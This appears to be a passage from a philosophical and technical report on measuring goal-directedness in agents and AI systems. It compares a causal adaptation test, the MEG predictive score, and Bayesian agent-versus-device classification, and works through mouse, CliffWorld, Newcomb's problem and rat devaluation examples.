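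A mouse that steps right can get the cheese by landing on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left. Its expected utility is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, while stepping left gives 0.3. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, stepping right gives 0.3 and stepping left 0.7, so a mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change will switch. It will also switch if the cheese probabilities stay the same but the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way. If both things change, they cancel out and the mouse should step right again. A clockwork mouse that always rolls to the right would keep doing so in every case.

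The causal graph of a single trial contains the mouse's step, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues represent the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese separately, as mechanism variables, like the mouse's decision rule. If the mouse changes its behaviour when these two variables change, they draw arrows from both to its decision rule.

An experimenter who shoves the mouse sideways on one trial changes its position but gives it no chance to adapt. To change a mechanism variable, she has to alter the ice on every trial and wait for the mouse to learn and settle into stable behaviour. If the subjects are people, she can save time by telling them about the change.

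The same kind of experiment can separate means from ends. In one version, the mouse gets cheese with a fixed probability wherever it stands. If it stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese, but if it keeps responding, it cares about position for its own sake. A further check disconnects the mouse's step from everything that follows. A mouse that was adapting because of what its steps achieve should then stop adapting altogether.

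The full procedure generalises these experiments. For each pair of variables, an investigator varies one while holding everything else fixed, and draws an arrow if the other changes. She does the same for mechanism variables, then runs the two disconnection checks on every arrow between them. If an arrow passes both checks, the variable whose mechanism responds counts as a decision, and the variable whose mechanism it responds to counts as a goal. Decisions linked to the same goal belong to one agent.

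Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct agents and goals under five assumptions. The most demanding are that agents know about every intervention and always choose the best response, which no real mouse does, and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. Another assumption, that different agents have separate goals, fails when a robot helps a person get what the person wants. The procedure then counts the two as a single agent.

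The result also depends on which variables the investigator includes. In a graph with variables for a thermometer's blueprint, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If the investigator leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If she leaves out the readings instead, the thermometer becomes the goal. Kenton and colleagues find each description reasonable, since people talk in all these ways.

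Kenton and colleagues apply their test to a content recommender that earns reward for the clicks a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks. Other researchers had proposed this design and argued that it would have no incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past users' clicks. If people began to react differently to recommended content, the predictions would change, and the recommender's decision rule would change with them, so it would be adapting to its influence on people's opinions. The test can reveal this adaptation, which an ordinary causal graph of the system doesn't show.

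### Thermostats and finished policies

A thermostat fails the adaptation test on its own, as the earlier example of the heater and the cooler showed, but passes when considered together with its designers. Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict on most systems produced by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and an algorithm strengthens those that lead to reward. They count the training process as an agent because it would produce a different policy if the environment changed and training resumed. The trained policy generally doesn't qualify, since it usually stays fixed when the environment changes.

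This is awkward for anyone who wants to know what a finished system is trying to do. A trained policy may solve hundreds of mazes and still fail the test, because its rule would stay the same if its movements began to have different effects. A policy that can learn about its surroundings while it runs might pass. Kenton and colleagues defend their verdict as an insight into where simple agents get their goal-directedness, which brings them close to the historical account. For a thermostat or a finished policy, only the process that made it can satisfy the "because" in Wright's formula.

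### Scoring a goal by its predictions

To calculate MEG, an investigator starts with a candidate goal, stated as a utility function, and predicts how a system with that goal would behave. Since a clumsy system may still be pursuing the goal, MacDermott and colleagues consider every expected utility the system could attain, not just the highest. For each one, they find the policy that attains it and is otherwise as random as possible.

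Entropy measures that randomness. For a choice between two options, it is highest when both are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The mouse from the beginning of this report sees the cheese and gets +1 for reaching it or −1 for missing it. It can achieve an expected utility of 0.6 by succeeding every time the cheese is on the left and 60% of the time when it is on the right. The highest-entropy way to achieve the same utility is to succeed 80% of the time on both sides. The investigator predicts this second pattern because the goal and the level of success give her no reason to expect a difference between left and right.

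All these predictions depend on a single number, β. For this mouse, the predicted probability of moving towards the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β). If β is zero, the predicted movement is random. If β is large and positive, the mouse is predicted to reach the cheese nearly always, and if β is negative, it is predicted to tend to walk away from it.

Suppose the mouse actually moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The accuracy of each of these predictions is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, so a perfect prediction has an accuracy of 0 and worse ones have negative accuracy. Predicting 80% gives 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting 90% gives −0.54, and predicting 60% gives −0.59. The best prediction is therefore 80%, for which β is ln 2.

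Finally, the investigator subtracts what she could have achieved by guessing. Giving each direction a probability of one half has an accuracy of ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. The same calculation for other mice gives these scores:

| Probability of moving towards the cheese | Expected utility | MEG |
|---|---|---|
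| 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.19 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the system is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random. A score of 0.19 from a single move is weak evidence, but the scores add up over repeated trials. After 24 trials with the 80% mouse, the expected total is about 4.6, which corresponds to odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of the goal.

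Longer tasks require more calculation because the value of a move depends on later moves. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and assumes that later choices will be as imperfect as the present one. It then adjusts β until the predicted policy earns the same expected utility as the real one. This requires only the ability to run different policies, not a complete causal graph.

If she doesn't know what the goal might be, she can try a class of utility functions and keep the highest score. For the mouse, there are only three to consider: getting the cheese is better than missing it, worse, or no different. In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues use a neural network to represent the utility function and improve it step by step. This search may not find the best utility function, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score.

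### What follows from the definition

Doubling a utility function or adding a constant to it leaves MEG unchanged. MEG builds on the usual technique for inferring goals from behaviour, which lacks this property if a known utility function is simply inserted into it. That technique would predict a mouse that always gets the cheese with an accuracy of −0.13 for the original utilities and −0.018 for the doubled ones, as if the mouse were pursuing the second goal more. MEG avoids this problem because β can halve when the utilities double. Multiplying the utilities by −1 also leaves MEG unchanged, which is why the table above is symmetrical.

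The minimum score is zero, which random behaviour gets. The maximum is the logarithm of the number of options, added up over all decisions. A single choice between two directions can score at most ln 2, or 0.69, while ten choices among four directions can score up to 13.9, so raw scores from tasks of different sizes are hard to compare. A system reaches the maximum if it follows the only optimal policy. If many policies are equally good, following one of them is weaker evidence of pursuit and may score less.

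The theorem that gives the rain dancer a score of zero has a short proof. If no action affects the outcome, every policy has the same expected utility, and the highest-entropy policy with that utility is to act at random. The goal therefore predicts behaviour no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard test this reasoning with a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. They think the verdict may depend on how one formalises the case, since the mouse's choices lead to different states. But if the utility function rewards only ending up in the hole, all policies still have the same expected utility, and the score is zero however one draws the graph. Their objection is stronger if utility also depends on, say, the time of arrival.

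The last main result concerns what MacDermott and colleagues call pseudo-terminal goals. Suppose a mouse can press a lever, and cheese appears with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't. The lever is the only link between the mouse's choice and the cheese. An investigator can then assign a utility of 0.9 to a pressed lever and 0.1 to an unpressed one, and every policy will have the same expected utility as it had for cheese. Assuming that the mouse wants to press levers therefore lets her make every prediction she could make by assuming that it wants cheese. In general, if some intermediate variables carry all the dependence between a system's decisions and an outcome, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the outcome.

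This makes measurement easier. An investigator needn't wait a week to test a system that is working towards something next week, because it must also register as working towards something tomorrow. But this also means MEG can't show whether the lever is a means or an end. The adaptation test can show this, because an experimenter can disconnect the lever from the cheese and see whether the mouse keeps pressing.

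### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested their algorithms in CliffWorld, a simulated grid four squares high and ten wide. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind blows the agent one square further up than its chosen move would take it. The agent gets a reward of +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

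The first experiment used policies that mix the best moves with random ones. The researchers scored each policy against the environment's own reward (known utility) and against the best utility function their neural network could find (unknown utility).

| Share of random moves | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
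| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policies become more random, as they should. The known-utility scores, however, are surprisingly low. An optimal policy for a one-square goal scores 37.8 in the second experiment, while a policy that makes one move in ten at random scores only 2.4 here. A likely reason is that MEG predicts fewer mistakes where mistakes lose more utility, whereas these policies move at random just as often beside the cliff as far from it. If so, a system can score low because its mistakes don't follow the pattern MEG predicts, rather than because it has little interest in the goal.

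In the second experiment, every policy was optimal, but the researchers extended the goal from one square to as many as four, which made it easier to reach.

| Length of the goal in squares | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that the known-utility score falls as the goal gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of pursuit. The score does fall up to three squares, but it rises from 16.8 to 18.9 at four, and they don't explain why. The overall trend supports their interpretation despite this exception.

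The unknown-utility score for a one-square goal, 34.3, is also lower than the known-utility score. The search could have returned a utility function that matched the real reward, so the true maximum must be at least as high as the known-utility score. The search therefore fell at least 3.5 short of the maximum, even in a world of forty squares.

With longer goals, the unknown-utility score stays high because an optimal agent heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the agent's path better than the reward it was given, so the best-predicting goal is narrower than the one the agent was optimising. A strict follower of Dennett could accept that the narrower goal is the agent's goal, but anyone who agrees with List that prediction is only evidence of a goal should treat attributing the narrower goal as an error.

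### Where the score can mislead

A system will score low if it pursues something the investigator didn't measure. The score also depends on how much detail the investigator records. For example, a robot might fetch whichever of two balls its owner names. If the owner names each ball half the time and the investigator records only which ball arrives, no preference over balls predicts the robot's choices better than chance. If the investigator also records the instruction, the robot gets the maximum score. As the metronome example showed, it is useless to score a system for pursuing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against scoring a language model for pursuing the text it writes.

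The score also depends on which situations the system encounters. Two policies might differ only in their first move, which leads one into a maze that it solves skilfully and the other into an empty room where it wanders about. Their scores can differ enormously, even though the policies would behave identically in the same place. And if the cheese is always in the same corner, wanting cheese and wanting to be in that corner predict the same behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as in the adaptation test, might distinguish true goals from such alternatives, but they leave this to future work.

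MacDermott and colleagues argue that a mouse that always avoids the cheese should score the same as one that always reaches it, because neither is likely to do so by accident. They add that anyone who prefers a negative score for the first mouse can multiply MEG by −1 whenever a policy does worse than chance. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses negative scores in this case, and compares a system's performance with what its own abilities would allow rather than with perfect play. The unsigned score is enough to tell whether cheese matters to a system at all, but signed scores seem better for finding out what the system wants.

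### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal with chance, but most things that lack goals, such as clocks, don't behave at random. An earlier paper, *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018), instead compares a goal with a mechanical explanation. It calls a system an agent if its behaviour is better described as optimising a function, and a device if it is better described as a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. The method starts with equal probabilities for the two descriptions and uses Bayes' rule to update them on the system's behaviour.

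The test case was a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent was trying to reach one of the balloons, with some probability of a wrong move at each step. A device reacted only to what was in front of it and to its own last move. These two inputs have 24 combinations, which gives about 10^14 possible devices even without random errors.

A triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps was classed as a device, with odds of hundreds of millions to one. One that followed the walls was also classed as a device, although a casual observer might have said it wanted to avoid them. A triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon was classed as an agent, with odds of roughly 900 to 1. Another took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, yet the odds that it was an agent were nearly 100,000 to 1, probably because the longer journey supplied more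 evidence. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another looked more like a device until the researchers allowed agents to switch goals. A triangle that made 100 random moves had a 0.92 probability of being a device, though neither explanation predicted its moves well.

These results depend on which devices and goals the investigator considers and how probable she thinks they are beforehand. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability. They also discuss giving simpler descriptions more weight. However, a device can contain a planning program together with a goal, so every agent can also be described as a device, with a somewhat longer description. The agent description can therefore be favoured only by a limited margin, however much the system does. They suggest penalising devices for the computing time they need, which gives a device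 with a built-in planner a large penalty.

The informal examples Orseau and colleagues give conflict with the adaptation test. They treat a thermostat as a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, has a network that chooses good moves without looking ahead. They see a strong case for describing this network in terms of goals, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its connections. Kenton and colleagues don't count a fixed network like this as an agent unless the training that produced it is included.

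### The objections each side raises

Kenton and colleagues object to the 2018 measure because a system with only two possible actions already has a very short description, and mentioning a goal can't make it shorter. Their own test still works for such systems, as the icy mouse example shows. They also object that the measure depends only on what a system actually does, so it might count the rock that happens to block a pipe as an agent.

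The second objection seems stronger against MEG. Orseau and colleagues can reply that a rock is easy to describe as a device, but MEG includes no such alternative description. If a rock could have been any of three sizes and only its actual size stops the water, its size counts as choosing the uniquely best option, and it gets the maximum score of ln 3. An investigator who excludes the rock because its size isn't a decision has judged that it isn't an agent before measuring anything.

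MacDermott and colleagues criticise the adaptation test because it requires someone to decide which variables are mechanisms. In their example, the position of the cheese can be treated as an ordinary variable that the mouse sees on each trial. The mouse then follows one unchanging rule, "go where the cheese is". An investigator could equally treat the position of the cheese as a mechanism, in which case the mouse changes its rule whenever the cheese moves. The adaptation test finds an agent only in the second description, though the mouse does the same thing in both.

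Kenton and colleagues do offer a criterion for mechanisms, which is that they stay the same across repeated trials. But the investigator still has to decide what counts as a trial, and for an animal in the wild there may be no natural answer. The criticism is therefore fair, although others can still check the result if the investigator reports her choice.

MacDermott and colleagues also prefer a score to a yes-or-no verdict, and they treat utility as something an observer attributes rather than a variable in the world. They stress that people can run their algorithms, while the adaptation test remains theoretical. The main disadvantage they concede is that a MEG score may not apply outside the situations in which it was measured.

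### Extensions since 2025

Recent work has developed the adaptation test more than it has MEG. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases a definition of agency in AI systems on the test. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, extend the test to groups and repair two weaknesses in it.

Anything counts as an agent if its utility function gives every outcome the same value, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its choices differ between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. They also define utility as a function of variables rather than as a variable. If one person wants more bicycles in the world and another wants fewer, their utilities are two ways of valuing the same number, and it would be wrong to treat them as separate effects of it. This definition also answers one of the complaints about the original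 test.

Their extension solves a puzzle about a common design for learning systems, in which one part, the actor, chooses the actions that another part, the critic, rates highly. The critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither part is trying to obtain reward, yet the system as a whole seems to be. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that a coarser causal graph, with a single agent, would also describe the system correctly. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this for a one-step version by showing that interventions in the coarse graph match interventions in the detailed one, and that the combined agent responds optimally to reward.

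They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They changed citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict each country's pollution by treating the country as one agent. The baseline prediction was that pollution would stay at its level from before the change. Compared with this baseline, treating countries as agents reduced the error by 88.6% with median voting and by 95.0% with a scheme that charges voters for the costs they impose on others. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, it increased the error by 9.3%. The utility functions attributed to the countries had the same mathematical form as the citizens', which made prediction easier than it would be with real countries.

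Rajcic and Søgaard argue that interactions between agents are a problem for MEG. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on the other's decision rule. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the necessary calculations quickly become unmanageable. The adaptation test can represent such cases, since it allows decision rules to influence each other in a circle, but this doesn't reduce the computation required.

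*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) separates two things that MEG combines. Its "agency" is the difference between the highest and lowest probability of an outcome that a system could bring about. For the icy mouse, this is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Its "intention quotient" runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close the system's policy comes to achieving or avoiding the outcome. Reporting both numbers would distinguish a system with little influence from one that has a lot but doesn't use it. MEG can be low in either case.

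Combining a predictive score with changes to the environment is still mostly a proposal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the investigator can design new environments and observe everything relevant. The agent would also have to maximise its utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to each new environment.

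### Testing the causal account or assuming it

MacDermott and colleagues calculate what a goal predicts by considering only the utility that each policy would bring about. Their theorem that nothing can be goal-directed towards what it can't affect follows from this method, so it is not evidence for the causal account. Someone who thinks the rain dancer is pursuing rain will see her score of zero as a fault in the measure.

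MEG can still test narrower claims, such as the claim that a mouse's movements are organised around cheese, which would fail if the mouse scored close to zero. No score would refute the general claim that pursuit is a matter of effects, because an investigator who finds zero for every outcome she tries can conclude that the system has no goals or that she has measured the wrong variables. Testing the causal account itself would require comparing its predictions with those of a rival account of how acts serve goals, and MEG compares them only with chance.

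The adaptation test requires more than influence, and the rock fails it. But the test also assumes part of the causal account, because a response counts only if it disappears when the action no longer has any effects. Kenton and colleagues describe a case where this goes wrong. Two agents each make a choice that affects only the other's payoff. The first agent's decision rule influences the second agent's rule, and through it the first agent's own payoff, although no single act by the first agent affects that payoff. Their procedure doesn't identify the first agent as an agent. On the rule-based account, this agent could be pursuing its payoff through its rule, and Kenton and colleagues leave open how to extend the procedure to agents that use such influence.

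The adaptation test can count rain as the rain dancer's goal even when her MEG for rain is zero. Suppose engineers built a cloud-seeding machine that they could set to respond either to dancing or to standing still, and told her each time they changed the setting. If she danced or stood still to match the setting, she would pass the test, and rain would be her goal. Her MEG for rain would still be zero for all the dancing she did before they switched the machine on.

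## What the measures say about a system that acts on evidence

MEG and the adaptation test both count only the effects of a system's actions. Neither MacDermott and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues try their procedure on a system that treats its own actions as evidence. The example below uses such a system, and its scores are original calculations, not published results.

A system faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly. Before each choice, it learns whether the predictor is 99% or 50% accurate, and each accuracy occurs half the time. The predictor is equally accurate whichever choice the system makes. System E takes one box when the accuracy is 99% and both boxes when it is 50%. System C always takes both. The candidate goal is money, with one unit of utility per dollar.

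### The causal score

As in the original problem, intervening on the act does not change the contents of the opaque box, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. This advantage is the same in both contexts, even if the chance that the box is full differs between them.

MEG's model policies depend only on such advantages. For any β, the predicted odds of taking both boxes are e^(1,000β) to 1, whatever the predictor's accuracy. Every model policy therefore takes both boxes with the same probability q in both contexts.

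For C, the best prediction is q = 1. Its accuracy is 0, and subtracting the −0.69 of a random guess gives a score of 0.69, the maximum. E takes both boxes in half of the rounds, so the accuracy is ½ ln q + ½ ln(1 − q). This is highest at q = ½, where it is −0.69 (q = 0.6 gives −0.71). E's score is −0.69 − (−0.69) = 0. A system that tosses a coin gets the same score, although anyone who knows the predictor's accuracy can predict E perfectly.

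Scoring the two contexts separately doesn't help. E then gets 0.69 in each, but β is positive at 50% and negative at 99%, as if E wanted money in some rounds and wanted to avoid it in others.

An investigator who searches for the best utility function over amounts of money will reach a stranger conclusion, that E likes money but would rather have $1,000,000 than $1,001,000. Suppose she assigns 0 to leaving with nothing, 2 to $1,000, 10 to $1,000,000 and 9 to $1,001,000. In the first context, E's box is full 99% of the time, so taking both changes its expected utility by 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 2 = −0.97. In the second, the change is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. This utility function predicts E perfectly and gives it the maximum score. The investigator could refute her conclusion by offering E a direct choice between the two sums.

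### Conditioning instead of intervening

Now replace the intervention with conditioning, so that the value of an act is the average payoff given that act.

| Predictor's accuracy | One box | Both boxes | Advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 |

A large positive β now predicts that E takes one box in the first context and both in the second, which is what E does. The accuracy approaches 0 and E scores 0.69.

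C is harder to fit. It never takes one box, but a positive β predicts that it will at 99%, and a very negative β predicts that it will at 50%. Because the advantage at 99% is 979 times larger, a slightly negative β can fit C's choice there almost perfectly while leaving the prediction at 50% close to chance. The best value is about −0.0000077 per dollar, which predicts that C takes both boxes with probability 0.9995 at 99% and 0.498 at 50%. The accuracy is ½ ln 0.9995 + ½ ln 0.498 = −0.35, and the score is 0.34. No other value does better, because MacDermott and colleagues show that accuracy as a function of β has a single peak.

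Average winnings confirm the sign. C averages ($11,000 + $501,000) / 2 = $256,000, which is less than the $500,500 average from choosing at random, while E averages $745,500. C's signed score is −0.34, which classifies it as a system that works against getting money.

So each version gives the highest score to the system that chooses by the same kind of expectation that the version itself uses. A low causal MEG can mean that a system isn't organised around money, or that it is organised around money but chooses by conditioning.

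The conditioning version is hard to apply to an act the system never takes. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, point out that one cannot condition on an act with zero probability, so they require an agent's model to leave some uncertainty about its own acts. At 99% accuracy, E never takes both boxes, so its record has no data on what happens when it does. The investigator has to trust the stated accuracy, watch similar systems, or wait for E to take both boxes by mistake.

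### Choosing the rule instead of the act

A defender of the causal account can object that both calculations used the wrong variable. If the predictor works by examining E's program, E's decision rule is a cause of what he puts in the box.

Suppose the predictor runs the program once and, in the 99% context, predicts the opposite of the result 1% of the time. Let r be the probability with which a rule takes one box. The opaque box is full with probability 0.99r + 0.01(1 − r), and average winnings are $11,000 + $979,000r. If he tosses a coin instead, they are $501,000 − $1,000r. The coefficients of r are the advantages in the table above, so the scores are again 0.69 for E and −0.34 for C, but this time every step is an ordinary physical intervention.

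The result depends on whether intervening on a rule means setting each future act from outside or changing the program. Everitt and colleagues prove that setting each future act gives the same expectation about what comes next as setting only the next act. Someone who took over E's controls and carried out its rule by hand would not put a million in the box. To do that, she would have to change the program before the predictor examined it.

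The timing also affects MEG, because its algorithms require an investigator to run different policies and record the results. She measures the influence of rules if she installs each policy before the predictor looks, and the influence of acts if she installs it afterwards. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the question by assuming that each state of the environment depends only on the previous state and act. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that such an assumption fails whenever others respond to a system's policy, as when human drivers anticipate how a self-driving car will behave.

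*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) traces causal decision theory's trouble with Newcomb's problem to a similar gap in the chooser's causal map, which doesn't include her own decision function. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, does include a variable for the decision theory an agent follows. His standard is causal but applies to rules, since he judges a theory by how people would fare if something like education imposed it on a whole population.

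C could accept it too. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, an agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal chooser signs if the prediction hasn't been made yet. With a 99% accurate predictor, it would average $690,000 with the contract and $11,000 without it. An evidential chooser doesn't need the contract, since it will take one box anyway.

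This result fits the words "having a particular causal effect on the environment", since E's rule does have that effect. But the causal account is supposed to be about behaviour, and what E does at 99% costs it $1,000. A defender who moves the decision variable from the act to the rule keeps causation but gives up the claim that the act itself must have the effect. That seems to me to concede most of the rule-based account.

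The two accounts still differ on copies. A system could play the Prisoner's Dilemma half the time against an exact copy and half the time against a stranger who tosses a coin, cooperating only with the copy. With the payoffs used earlier for the twins, defecting is worth $1,000 more in both contexts if we change only this system's rule, so its causal score is 0. If we change the rule wherever it runs, cooperating with the copy is worth $999,000 more, and the score is 0.69. The physical version of the causal account therefore detects E's goal but not this system's.

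### The adaptation test

Influence through a rule could also be an accident, like the rock's influence on the water. E's designers might have made it choose by conditioning without thinking about predictors that read programs. The adaptation test is supposed to exclude accidents, and at first E seems to pass, because E's choice changes if an experimenter raises the predictor's accuracy from 50% to 99% and tells E.

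The formal procedure treats this response differently. It varies one thing at a time and fixes everything else from outside, including how the opaque box gets filled. Suppose the experimenter fills the box in nine rounds out of ten and tells E so. The contents no longer depend on E's program, and E's choice is no longer evidence about them, so E takes both boxes, as C does. It would do the same if she filled the box in one round out of ten. Accuracy is a relation between E's rule and the contents, so fixing the contents removes it.

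The procedure still correctly classifies E as an agent whose goal is money, but only because of the small box, not the million. If the experimenter replaces the $1,000 with a bill for $1,000, E leaves it behind, and E stops responding to such changes once its choice has no effect on its pay.

Removing the small box isolates the million. E now presses a button marked "one" or "both", but the press has no effect, and E receives whatever is in the opaque box either way. With a 99% predictor, E still presses "one", because pressing it is evidence that the box contains the million. The procedure counts a response only if it disappears when the act has no effects. E's response persists, so the procedure finds no agent.

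Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent chooses the best rule given how everything else works, and that it always picks the same rule when several are equally good. If the predictor's behaviour is held fixed, the two buttons are equally good, so under these assumptions E should never switch between them. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents would learn to break these assumptions by working through their own rules.

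One possible repair is to disconnect the rule as well as the act. The experimenter could hide E's program from the predictor and give him other information instead, such as a serial number that correlates with one-boxing. She would tell E about the change and keep the predictor's accuracy at 99%. A system that was using its rule to fill the box should then stop pressing "one", while a system that responds to evidence as such should continue, as long as its press is still evidence about its serial number. This would separate two kinds of system that neither the conditioning score nor the causal score for rules distinguishes.

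### The real graph or the believed one

So far E has known the truth about the predictor. If the experimenter lies to E and tosses a coin in every round, an investigator has to decide whose beliefs about the situation to use.

In reality, taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more in both contexts, even when the values are calculated by conditioning, and E scores 0. E still scores 0.69 in the situation it believes it is in. MacDermott and colleagues' own score has the same problem. Suppose a mouse has learned that pressing a lever brings cheese, and an experimenter secretly changes the wiring. The mouse keeps pressing the lever every time.

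| What pressing really does | Score on the real graph | Score on the believed graph |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the chance of cheese from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.69 |
| Lowers the chance of cheese from 0.9 to 0.1 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

These scores can be positive or negative, though MacDermott and colleagues treat the sign as optional. On the real graph, a mouse that is mistaken about the lever looks like one that is avoiding cheese. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* calls worse-than-random performance "anti-goal-directedness", a label that would suit the mouse avoiding cheese but not the mistaken one. Scoring on the believed graph gives the right result for the mistaken mouse. It also gives the rain dancer a positive score, because her believed graph has an arrow from dancing to rain.

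Sjölander makes the distinction explicit by giving each agent a variable for its own model of the world. The agent uses that model to choose its actions, but its success depends on the real world. The same division would suit a measure of goal pursuit, with one score on the believed graph for what the system is pursuing and another on the real graph for how far its behaviour promotes that goal.

It is hard to find out what the system believes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, behaviour alone can't reveal both a system's goal and its model of the world, because many pairings fit the same behaviour. For example, taking both boxes is C's best choice by conditioning if it wants money and thinks the predictor always tosses a coin, but also if it wants to avoid money and thinks the predictor is always 99% accurate. Both descriptions predict C perfectly. An investigator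 who may assign beliefs freely can give even a metronome a top score, by supposing that it wants to keep the sun in the sky and believes that ticking does so.

She therefore needs separate evidence about the system's beliefs, such as what it has been told or has seen. That evidence must also be current. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that doesn't know the true causal model, intervenes on variables, and revises its beliefs when it sees the effects. The mouse at the rewired lever would presumably revise its beliefs too after enough missed meals, so the graph it believes may change between its first press and its hundredth.

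Often the choice of graph will make little difference. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tests a model that predicts which of 24 places an agent is heading for. Removing the component that represents the agent's beliefs hardly affected the model's accuracy, while removing the one for desires reduced it substantially. But agents believed at most five places to be closed in any episode, so they had few false beliefs for the model to represent. Without the belief component, the model also couldn't predict what an agent would do if it thought a particular place was closed.

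Competence also narrows the gap. *Math for AI safety* describes a theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel about agents that can pursue a wide range of multi-step goals. An investigator can use such an agent's policy alone to estimate how its environment responds to its actions, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for goals made of n sequential steps. But the investigator has to know which goal the agent is pursuing each time, so the theorem can't be used to discover an unknown goal. Even knowing a system's world model may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) assumes that a causal model represents the AI's picture of the world, and derives only bounds on its choices there.

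Using the believed graph also lets the causal account explain E in a new way. E may not treat its choice as evidence at all, and may wrongly believe that taking one box puts the million there. Its believed graph would then have an arrow from the act to the contents, the causal calculation would use the same $979,000 and −$1,000, and E would score 0.69 as a causal chooser with a false belief. No score for E's choices between closed boxes can distinguish the two explanations, but opening the opaque box before E chooses would distinguish them. An evidential chooser that sees an empty box learns nothing more about it from its choice, so it takes both. A system that believes its choice fills the box should leave the $1,000 and wait for the million to appear.

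## Experiments on animals and people

Psychologists who study animal learning usually call an action goal-directed only if it depends both on what the animal has learned about the link between the action and its outcome and on how much the animal values that outcome now. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set out these two criteria in 1990, and Bernard Balleine and Dickinson used them in a 1998 review. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), Heyes and Dickinson restate the underlying idea that beliefs and desires explain an action only if it results from a desire for the outcome combined with a belief that the action brings it about.

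### Changing the value of the outcome

Christopher Adams and Dickinson tested for the desire in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and got another kind free. The experimenters then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds, until it rejected that kind. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again but delivered no pellets. Rats that had learned to dislike the pellets they had worked for pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free ones.

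If pressing had still produced the disliked food, the rats might have pressed less only because each press now had an unpleasant result. The experimenters therefore withheld the pellets, so that the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately: pressing produced this food, and this food made them ill.

The effect can disappear with practice. Adams found in 1982 that rats pressed less after devaluation if they had made 100 rewarded presses, but not if they had made 500. As Okasha explains, Dickinson calls an action habitual if the animal keeps doing it after the reward has lost its value.

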